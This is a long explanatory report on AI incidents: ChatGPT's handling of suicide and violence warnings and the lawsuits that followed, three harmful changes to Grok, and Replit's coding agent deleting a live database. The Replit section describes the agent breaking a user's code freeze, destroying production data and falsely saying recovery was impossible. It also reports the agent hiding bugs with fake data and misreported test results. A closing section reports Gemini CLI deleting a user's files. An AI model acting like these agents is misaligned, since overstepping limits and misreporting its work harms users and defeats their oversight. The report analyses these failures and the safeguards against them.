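The same calculation gives a very different result for suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people, according to *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, a Reuters report in Dawn. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimate might change significantly.

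With the same error rates, the illustrative software would correctly flag about 1.08 million people in that population and wrongly flag about 800,000. More than half of the warnings would now be correct. The main difficulty is that there would be too many correct warnings for people to follow up. Most of the correctly flagged users are presumably not about to attempt suicide, but no company could telephone a million people a week to find out, and police visits on that scale would be impossible and frightening.

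Automatic responses therefore have to handle most flagged conversations, so their failure in long conversations is more serious. Human help has to go to the users who appear to be at greatest risk. A sensible ranking would consider a user's age and how the flags accumulate, as well as the score of the latest message. If the family's figures are right, a 16-year-old with hundreds of flags at a rising rate would have ranked near the top, so the false-positive argument does little to explain why nobody looked at his case.

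### Privacy and over-reporting

Many people object to OpenAI reading conversations at all. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry response to the company's disclosure in August 2025 that it reviewed threatening chats and might report them to the police. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else. If they expect an employee or a police officer to read these things, some will stop and lose whatever help the chatbot could have given.

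False positives strengthen this objection, because a wrong flag intrudes on someone's privacy even if only a reviewer sees the conversation. In the illustration, staff read the conversations of about 800,000 harmless people every week to find 720 dangerous ones. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the intrusion but does not remove it.

Reports to the police can do more harm. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news coverage of a farmer in Brazil as evidence. Rijo recounts that the man allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his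 guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

This referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for things he would never have done. A court that saw only the user's messages would struggle to tell which, because a chatbot's replies can show whether a user was planning something or being drawn into a fantasy. OpenAI could address at least that part of the objection by giving investigators both sides of the conversation.

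Other companies face the same problem. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas.

Companies' own reports now account for a considerable share of what reaches the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. In the following three months, the company made more referrals over violence than both combined. Governments normally have to go through a legal process to get a user's messages, but OpenAI decides for itself when to make a referral.

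Even so, the objections apply mainly to bulk reporting, and the families' complaints are narrower. ChatGPT could have refused to give Raine dangerous information without reducing his privacy. Alerting his parents would have reduced it somewhat, but he was 16 and, if the complaint is right, the system had recorded his age. In the Tumbler Ridge case, staff had already read the conversations, so the main remaining drawback was that they might have reported a harmless person to the police. Any rule broad enough to require a report on Van Rootselaar would also require reports on people who would never hurt anyone. That seems acceptable if there are hundreds of such people and the police respond with care, but much less so if there are tens of thousands.

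### What OpenAI has changed

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their accounts to their teenager's. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Raine's case seems to have lacked something like this alert. But parents must set up the controls in advance, and those who don't know anything is wrong are probably less likely to do so.

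In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI announced a similar feature for adults that would let them name a trusted person to receive notifications. In April 2026, the company still described it as coming soon.

OpenAI has also worked on long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that its newest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in difficult ones. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can take them into account when the user starts a new chat. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. Its tests, published in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), covered both improvements:

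| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several separate conversations | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The figures show how much more often the model gave the intended safe response. They are hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. The summaries scored lower for factual accuracy (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance (4.93). An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as dangerous in later conversations.

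In late October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures against violence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. A pause might work better than a ban, since the user has less reason to open a second account and OpenAI can still see what happens on the first.

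OpenAI also promised a public safety report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but it has not yet said which data it will include. The reports could let outsiders judge the referral process, but only if they include the right numbers. The most useful would be how many accounts reviewers examined, how many they banned and reported, and how the reported cases turned out.

### Where the lawsuits stand

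Early in 2026 a Californian court combined cases about ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, which has kept growing. In October Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that had already helped bring a dozen complaints against OpenAI in the state, filed four more with other lawyers and expected them to be added to the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

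The Tumbler Ridge cases are in federal court in California. Thirty new plaintiffs joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). They included teachers, students and a principal, who allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued too, on 21 September.

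OpenAI wants the court to dismiss these cases, and has given several reasons:

- Any legal action belongs in British Columbia, where the shooting happened (Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).
- Conversations with AI deserve the same protection under the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, as books and video games (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).
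- OpenAI does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

Unlike a company with hundreds of millions of users, a psychotherapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and sees a limited number of people. The comparison is closer once a company's trained staff have read a particular user's conversations and considered whether to call the police. But if courts impose a duty only at that point, companies might have a reason to review fewer conversations.

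In early December a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so outsiders may be able to see what the reviewers saw in June 2025 and assess the decision.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They filed separately but share the same lawyers and much of the same text. The main charge, Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states' examples of harm include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. They also accuse the company of using flattery to make people dependent and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

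These suits could succeed even where a family's suit fails. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT helped cause their son's death, even though his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. A state that alleges deception can focus on what OpenAI promised and what it knew. British Columbia is asking for a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If it wins, a court would help decide when a chatbot company must call the police, which OpenAI has so far decided for itself.

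## Three changes to Grok that produced harmful output, May 2025 to January 2026

Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT were private, so outsiders could not see the warnings building up. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, writes many of its replies in public. When a user tags its account on X, the social network that xAI also owns, Grok posts a reply that anyone can read.

Between May 2025 and January 2026, three changes to Grok led it to post harmful material on X. xAI blamed one on an employee who bypassed its review process and another on old instructions that an update had restored. The last was an image-editing feature that produced what users asked for, so its harmful output is much harder to call an accident.

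### The unapproved change of May 2025

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely unsupported claim about attacks on white farmers, regardless of the subject. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast received one such reply after asking about a player's statistics.

xAI gave its explanation the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". This person had got round the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change and made three promises:

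- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person or explain how they had avoided review. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised, and cannot tell whether it was a political stunt, a protest or a botched experiment.

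By May 2025, xAI had already had three months' warning that one person could rewrite Grok's instructions alone. In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made that change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed it after users complained.

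### How a few lines change a whole service

OpenAI first responded to the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users by changing the system prompt, which doesn't require retraining. A bad prompt is dangerous because it can take effect just as quickly. The service sends the prompt to the model with every message, so if an employee edits it at 3:15, replies to all users can follow the new version by 3:16.

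Changes to Grok's prompt can have a large effect on its answers. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under successive versions of the prompt. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

The effect of changing a system prompt is also hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). A reviewer who judges a new line harmless may therefore be wrong about its effect.

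Software teams' usual controls for risky changes also work for prompts. A second person has to approve the change. Automatic tests then run it on a fixed set of cases, much like OpenAI's offline evaluations. Next, the team releases it to a small share of users, expands the release only if nothing goes wrong, and keeps the old version ready so that it can switch back within minutes. *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (Lee, 2025), written after the May episode, similarly recommends treating a prompt as part of the model, releasing it gradually and using measurements to decide when to withdraw it.

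A gradual release can limit the harm from a faulty prompt, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot posts 10,000 replies an hour and the prompt makes one reply in 100 hateful. If every reply uses the new prompt for 16 hours, the chatbot publishes about 1,600 hateful replies. If only 5 per cent of replies use it for the first hour, about five are hateful, and software that recognises them can stop the release there. A smaller trial could miss the fault. At 1 per cent, there would be only 100 replies in that hour, and a 37 per cent chance that none of them was hateful.

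### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". PolitiFact reported that over that weekend the company changed Grok's public system prompt, telling the model to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. According to Fortune (2025), the prompt required such claims to be substantiated.

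On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, at one point called itself "MechaHitler", and posted antisemitic replies, some without provocation. That day xAI removed the line about political incorrectness and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It also thanked X's millions of users for helping it find problems quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)).

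xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July and gave a different cause, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok had unexpectedly brought back a set of outdated instructions. xAI's engineers found the harmful lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the bad behaviour stops. They blamed three instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to answer "just like a human" and be engaging.

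This explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that imitates the tone of a thread will tend to write hateful things in a hateful thread. xAI deserves credit for giving far more detail than it did in May and for quoting lines that embarrassed it.

But the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the system prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, Grok's training left it less resistant than its competitors, and the old instructions exposed this weakness. Removing them would then stop the harmful output without fixing the weakness. xAI said it had also restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse, but outsiders cannot check how well that worked.

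The episode later affected Grok 4, a new model. It has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI corrected this with another prompt change, and this time published the details on GitHub.

### Whether xAI kept its May promises

The July episode came less than eight weeks after xAI's promises and tested most of them.

| Control | May 2025 | xAI's promise | July 2025 |
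|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Existed, but somebody got round it | Make review unavoidable | Unclear; xAI blamed an update, not a rogue employee |
| Automatic tests before release | No sign of any that worked | None | Did not stop the update |
| Gradual release | No sign of one | None | No sign of one |
| Monitoring | Automated systems did not stop the replies | Staff on duty day and night | Staff noticed in the morning |
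| Quick reversal | Within hours | Respond faster | After 16 hours |
| Public prompts | Not yet on GitHub | Publish them there | The lines at fault were missing |

The times are the most telling evidence on monitoring. The update was live for sixteen hours, from 11 PM to 3 PM the next day. xAI says it noticed the bad replies in the morning and began investigating immediately, so the update stayed live for at least three hours after that. Pausing Grok's replies before looking for the cause would have done the company little harm. The promised team may have existed and seen nothing alarming overnight, but it evidently responded no faster than the company had in May.

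Ordinary tests would probably have caught the May change, because the fault appeared in answers to harmless questions. The July fault depended partly on what other people had written in the thread, so testers would have needed to include hostile threads, an obvious case for a chatbot that replies to strangers on X.

xAI has a better record of publishing prompts than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that xAI regularly released the full text of Grok's prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading systems. But Willison pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the published history. He suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Gruber (2025) was harsher, noting that xAI's main argument for trusting it after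 May had been that it published Grok's prompts.

The omission may have been accidental. If the update restored old instructions by mistake, the staff who maintained the public copy may not have known that Grok was receiving them. In that case, automatic publication would help only if it copied the full text sent to Grok. xAI could also compare that text with the approved version and block any differences, which would have caught the May and July changes.

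### Sexualised pictures of real people

The third episode began around 25 December 2025, after an update to Grok's image tools. X users could attach a photograph of a real person and ask Grok in a few words to alter it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that they used this to undress women and children in the images or put them in sexual poses, and that some of the altered pictures showed children suffering physical harm. Grok posted pictures as public replies, so the person shown and anyone who knew them could come across them.

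Nobody outside the company knows how many pictures there were. The published figures measure different things:

- AI Forensics, a research group, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women (Computer Weekly).
- The estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is a rate. Booth cites it without giving the method or the hours it covers. If Grok had kept up that rate all day, it would have made about 160,000 images.
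- Vergnolle gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

The AI Forensics study has the clearest method, but it measures a share rather than a total. Its "minimal attire" category is also broad and could include a fictional character in a swimsuit or somebody who edited their own holiday photograph. The hourly rate is a better indication of scale, but multiplying it by the length of the episode is risky because demand presumably rose as the trend spread and fell when xAI restricted the tools. Regulators say only that some of the images of children "may amount to" child sexual abuse material, since that is a legal classification. xAI could resolve most of these uncertainties from its own logs.

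### What xAI restricted and how it defended itself

At the start of January, X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X also said it would permanently suspend these users and report them to the police. Musk accused Grok's critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

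The company then limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and used location data to block such images in countries where they are illegal (RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*). By 15 January, three weeks after the episode began, X was saying it had measures to stop the account from making intimate images of people.

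Blocking the edits addresses the problem directly, while charging for the tools only reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify. Someone willing to pay could still abuse the feature if the other restrictions failed.

Some material remained online for months. In June 2026, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). These pictures may date from before January, so they are stronger evidence of poor removal than of continued production. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing.

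xAI's argument about responsibility has some force. A man who asks for a naked picture of a colleague has done something wrong whichever tool he uses, and many other tools would oblige him. But the comparison with uploading is weak. Someone who uploads a picture already has it, whereas here Grok made the picture and published it from the company's own account. Punishing the user later also does little for the woman in the photograph once others have copied it.

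### Accidental faults and foreseeable risks

If xAI's account of May is true, the company did not intend the harmful replies, although the February episode had made a repeat quite likely. July was less clearly an accident. Nobody seems to have intended to restore the old instructions, but someone at xAI had written them, and the company was deliberately making Grok less cautious that same week. A company that does this should expect some offensive answers and test for them, even if it could not have predicted these particular ones.

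The image feature was a product decision, and it worked as designed. Atherton's list of incidents includes sexual images, all allegedly made with AI, of middle-school pupils in Pennsylvania in March 2025 and of at least 400 minors at a school in Mexico, reported in November. When the feature put a free photo editor inside a huge social network a month later, this kind of misuse was well known and similar requests were predictable.

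X apparently did not assess this risk, at least in the risk reports that European law requires it to publish. Vergnolle found that none of the company's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

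Vergnolle concludes that the safeguards "were not missing by accident". There is strong evidence that xAI should have foreseen the harm, but weaker evidence that anyone at the company did foresee it and went ahead regardless, which would be more serious. Investigators with access to internal messages may be able to find out.

### The regulators' response

Malaysia and Indonesia took the most drastic action, blocking Grok in January 2026. A block works immediately and needs no lengthy investigation, but it also stops every legitimate use and can't prevent someone abroad from using Grok to make harmful pictures of a Malaysian woman.

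In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its new measures, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service (SCL, 2026, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*).

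Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found a fault, unrelated to the reports about Grok, that let some accounts see pornography on X without proof of age, and X corrected it. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from legal but harmful content to concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It has not yet issued even a provisional finding against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

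The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess serious risks and send the Commission a special report before they deploy a feature that critically affects those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X met these requirements for Grok, and said the risks "seem to have materialised" (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). It had not reached a decision by 3 December.

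### The EU ban on "nudification" systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has forbidden anyone to sell, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky quotes the legal text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

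The ban also affects general-purpose tools such as Grok. Providers may put a system on the EU market only if it has adequate safeguards against making this material, such as safe prompt design or software that detects abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Before launch, a company now needs safeguards that xAI added after an outcry.

It is less clear how much of Grok's output would be illegal under the new rule. A picture that puts a real woman in a bikini is sexualised and would count towards the AI Forensics figure, but it does not obviously show "intimate parts". The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

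Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another law when it had not yet enforced its existing one. She has a good point about X, since the existing law already required the company to assess the risk. But that law's strictest duties cover only the largest platforms, and much of this material is elsewhere. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men depicted in, or associated with, deepfake pornography, although manipulated images were live for only eight, all women. They write that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU.

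Such sites are hard to punish, so the Commission is also pressing the companies that lead users to them. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). The next day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

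## The Replit coding agent that deleted a live database, July 2025

ChatGPT and Grok did harm through the text and pictures they produced, but a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands, can also do harm through the commands it runs. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company whose service builds apps from users' descriptions and hosts them, deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was making. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

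Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts on X, which include screenshots of the agent's messages. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" (the one that holds an app's live data).

### Nine days of vibe coding

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, and was building an app for its members. He was "vibe coding", or describing the software he wanted and leaving AI to write the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) covers his posts from 12 July, when he was delighted with a prototype built in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used".

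He then found that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported test results. In a video, he described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Replit had no setting for this, so he typed the order into the conversation. One instruction was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). He said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. His company's account, published by SaaStr, links those warnings to the freeze, while The Register links them to the fake data.

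On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database during the freeze. In a message he shared, the agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without asking. A command of that name normally makes a database's structure match the description in the app's code. Programmers run it routinely, but if the two differ it can delete whole tables and their data. SaaStr says the agent acted after its database queries came back empty. It may have been trying to repair a structure it treated as broken, though this is a guess.

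The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. These numbers first appeared in the agent's own message, which would be a poor source on its own, but SaaStr repeated them after recovering the data, when it was able to count the records.

### What Lemkin could restore

Replit has a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier state. The agent told Lemkin that the feature did not work for databases and that all earlier versions were gone. He tried it anyway, and it worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said a rollback covers database changes. Masad explained that the agent had not had access to the right internal documents.

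SaaStr describes the recovery as successful, so the lasting damage seems to have been lost time and trust. Some records still list the data loss as permanent, including the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incidents monitor. The most likely explanation is that early news reports repeated what the agent had said. The event still counts as an incident because a real business temporarily lost data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records, likewise distinguishes this case from flaws that researchers have only demonstrated.

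Lemkin went back to Replit and tried another freeze on 20 July. The agent broke it seconds after he posted that such freezes were impossible to enforce.

### Why an instruction is not a barrier

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call scaffolding. The two work in a loop:

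1. The scaffolding sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the tools it can use, such as a command line.
2. The model writes a reply, which may contain a command.
3. The scaffolding runs the command, with whatever access rights it has been given.
4. The scaffolding adds the result to the conversation and returns to the first step, until the model writes that the task is finished.

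Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes was added at the first step of this loop, as a few more lines of text. Such an instruction makes the model less likely to write a forbidden command at the second step, but if the model writes one anyway, nothing at the third step checks the command against the user's instructions.

The database checks permissions when a command runs. If the agent's account is not allowed to delete tables, the database rejects a command to delete one and returns an error, regardless of what the model has written or how it has misunderstood the task.

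Even a model that almost always follows instructions will eventually break one. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands a day and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of violating a freeze. The chance of at least one violation is then about 39 per cent on the first day and 99 per cent over nine days. Real errors are not independent, so the true odds would differ, but a tiny failure rate still adds up over thousands of commands. Repeating the order in capitals might lower that rate without bringing it to zero.

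Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools among the causes of agent incidents. They mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made system changes that left the machine unusable.

### The controls that would have mattered

Software teams have long protected live data with a handful of controls, and most of them were missing or incomplete here.

| Control | July 2025 | Afterwards |
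|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and production | One database served both purposes | Replit had begun separating them by 20 July 2025 |
| Credentials with limited rights | The agent could change live data | The agent can only read live data |
| Approval for destructive changes | Nothing made the agent wait | The user approves database changes when publishing the app |
| Tested backups | Rollback worked, but Lemkin had to find that out in an emergency | Replit made restoring easier and gave the agent its documentation |
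| A log outside the agent | The public evidence is mostly screenshots of the agent's messages | SaaStr still listed full audit trails as missing across the industry |

The first control would probably have been enough. A development database is a practice copy, so the user loses very little if an agent wipes it. Lemkin had learned from a chief technology officer never to touch the production database, but he and his colleagues had not realised that Replit used the same database for development and production.

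Two days after Lemkin posted about the deletion, Masad wrote in a reply quoted by LatestLY that Replit had started rolling out separate databases. Replit announced them on its blog the next day as a test version for new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), an index of company blogs. Lemkin had noted on 19 July that Replit was already saying improvements were on the way, so the company probably knew about the gap and had started closing it. Some older apps that users had copied from other apps still shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion.

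According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can see live data only through a read-only copy. Permissions enforce this limit, so it holds even if the model ignores the user's instructions. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because when a user publishes a new version of an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to production. If the agent has removed a column in development, publishing removes it from the live data too. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval before applying them.

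Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan without risk to their code. Sawers (2025) reports in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* that Replit had delivered it by 1 October 2025. In this mode the agent can read and discuss the project but cannot change code or data. This is about the closest Replit's users have come to an enforceable freeze, but it protects only those who select it, because the default is still "build mode". Before the release, SaaStr had doubted that such a mode would amount to a true freeze.

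In September 2025, Replit added a setting for how independently the agent works, from "Low" to "Max" (Replit, 2025). The company was thus limiting what the agent could damage while letting it do more by itself, which is sensible as long as the limits hold.

Lemkin recovered his data from a backup, but only because he ignored the agent's advice. If he had tested a restore before he stored important data, he would have known that it worked. Replit now keeps 7 or 28 days of history for production databases, depending on the customer's plan, so a user who notices missing records after a month may be unable to restore them.

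### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve risky commands is often the weakest safeguard, even though it looks like the simplest. People who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

If an agent asked for approval before each of its 500 daily commands, and each request took ten seconds to read properly, the user would spend nearly an hour and a half a day on approvals. If one command in 5,000 were dangerous, the user would see one about every ten days. Hardly anyone would stay attentive, and many would start approving requests without reading them or turn the requests off.

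Fortune (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Code can decide when the agent must ask for permission, and that some let it make more decisions alone, partly to save time. This can be reasonable, since an agent that cannot reach anything valuable doesn't need to ask very often.

Frequent approval requests create a problem similar to the one OpenAI faces with warnings about dangerous users, where too many false alarms make the real ones easy to miss. The agent should likewise ask rarely, and only about important actions. Permissions can block what it should never do, and backups can cover mistakes that are easy to undo, leaving a few irreversible actions for a person to consider.

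The wording of the request also matters. Lemkin would have learned very little from "Allow npm run db:push?", and he might well have approved the same command many times before without harm, whereas "This will delete 1,206 records from your live database" would have been hard to miss. The warnings Replit shows when users publish are closer to the second kind, but they still depend on the user's attention. For example, Replit tells users who rename a table or column to confirm the rename when asked, or they will lose the data in it.

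### The agent's confession as evidence

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked", that this was "a catastrophic failure on my part" and that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Fortune (2025) and many other outlets reported these statements as admissions.

The agent's explanations of why it deleted the database are weak evidence. A model has no private memory of why it wrote a command. When asked, it reads the conversation and produces an explanation that fits, much as it would for somebody else's mistake. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) adds that a model may describe its abilities differently even when asked the same question.

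The way a user questions a model also affects its answers. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale and, according to the engineer Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. A model that has just received a furious complaint is likely to produce a dramatic confession, whether or not the details are right.

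Some details were wrong. Lemkin had been vibe coding for nine days, not months, and earlier versions of the database still existed. The agent was probably right about which command it ran, since the command would have appeared in the conversation. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim to have deleted the database, and that he would have found it was wrong. This leaves some doubt about exactly what the command did to the data, although Masad confirmed that the agent deleted some of it.

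The agent's false statement about rollback may not have been intended to deceive. The agent lacked the relevant documentation, and models often fill such gaps with plausible guesses. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the fake data and test results, but the public record doesn't show what caused them.

A log of the agent's commands would settle most of this. The computer that runs the commands can record each one, with its time and result, in a file that the agent cannot edit. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep such logs and give them to investigators on request. They also see value in the reasoning that many models write before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards under pressure, though it may also be incomplete. Masad promised a post-mortem to determine exactly what had happened, according to NDTV.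 According to Plushcap's summary, the blog post that Replit published about the case on 29 July mainly presents new safety features.

### Later accidents

A week after Lemkin's posts, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta described how Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, had destroyed his files. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the agent misread a failed command as successful, and its later commands permanently deleted his work. Like Replit's agent, it wrote an extravagant confession, admitting to "gross incompetence".

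Gupta was working with files, so separate databases would not have helped him. He needed a backup, and software that checked whether each command had worked before running the next. In both cases, the underlying weakness was that the agent could permanently delete the only copy of something.

Several users of Antigravity, another Google coding tool, have since complained on Reddit that it wiped parts of their projects without permission, according to a press report quoted in flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning*. These are users' own accounts and don't include enough detail to determine which control failed.

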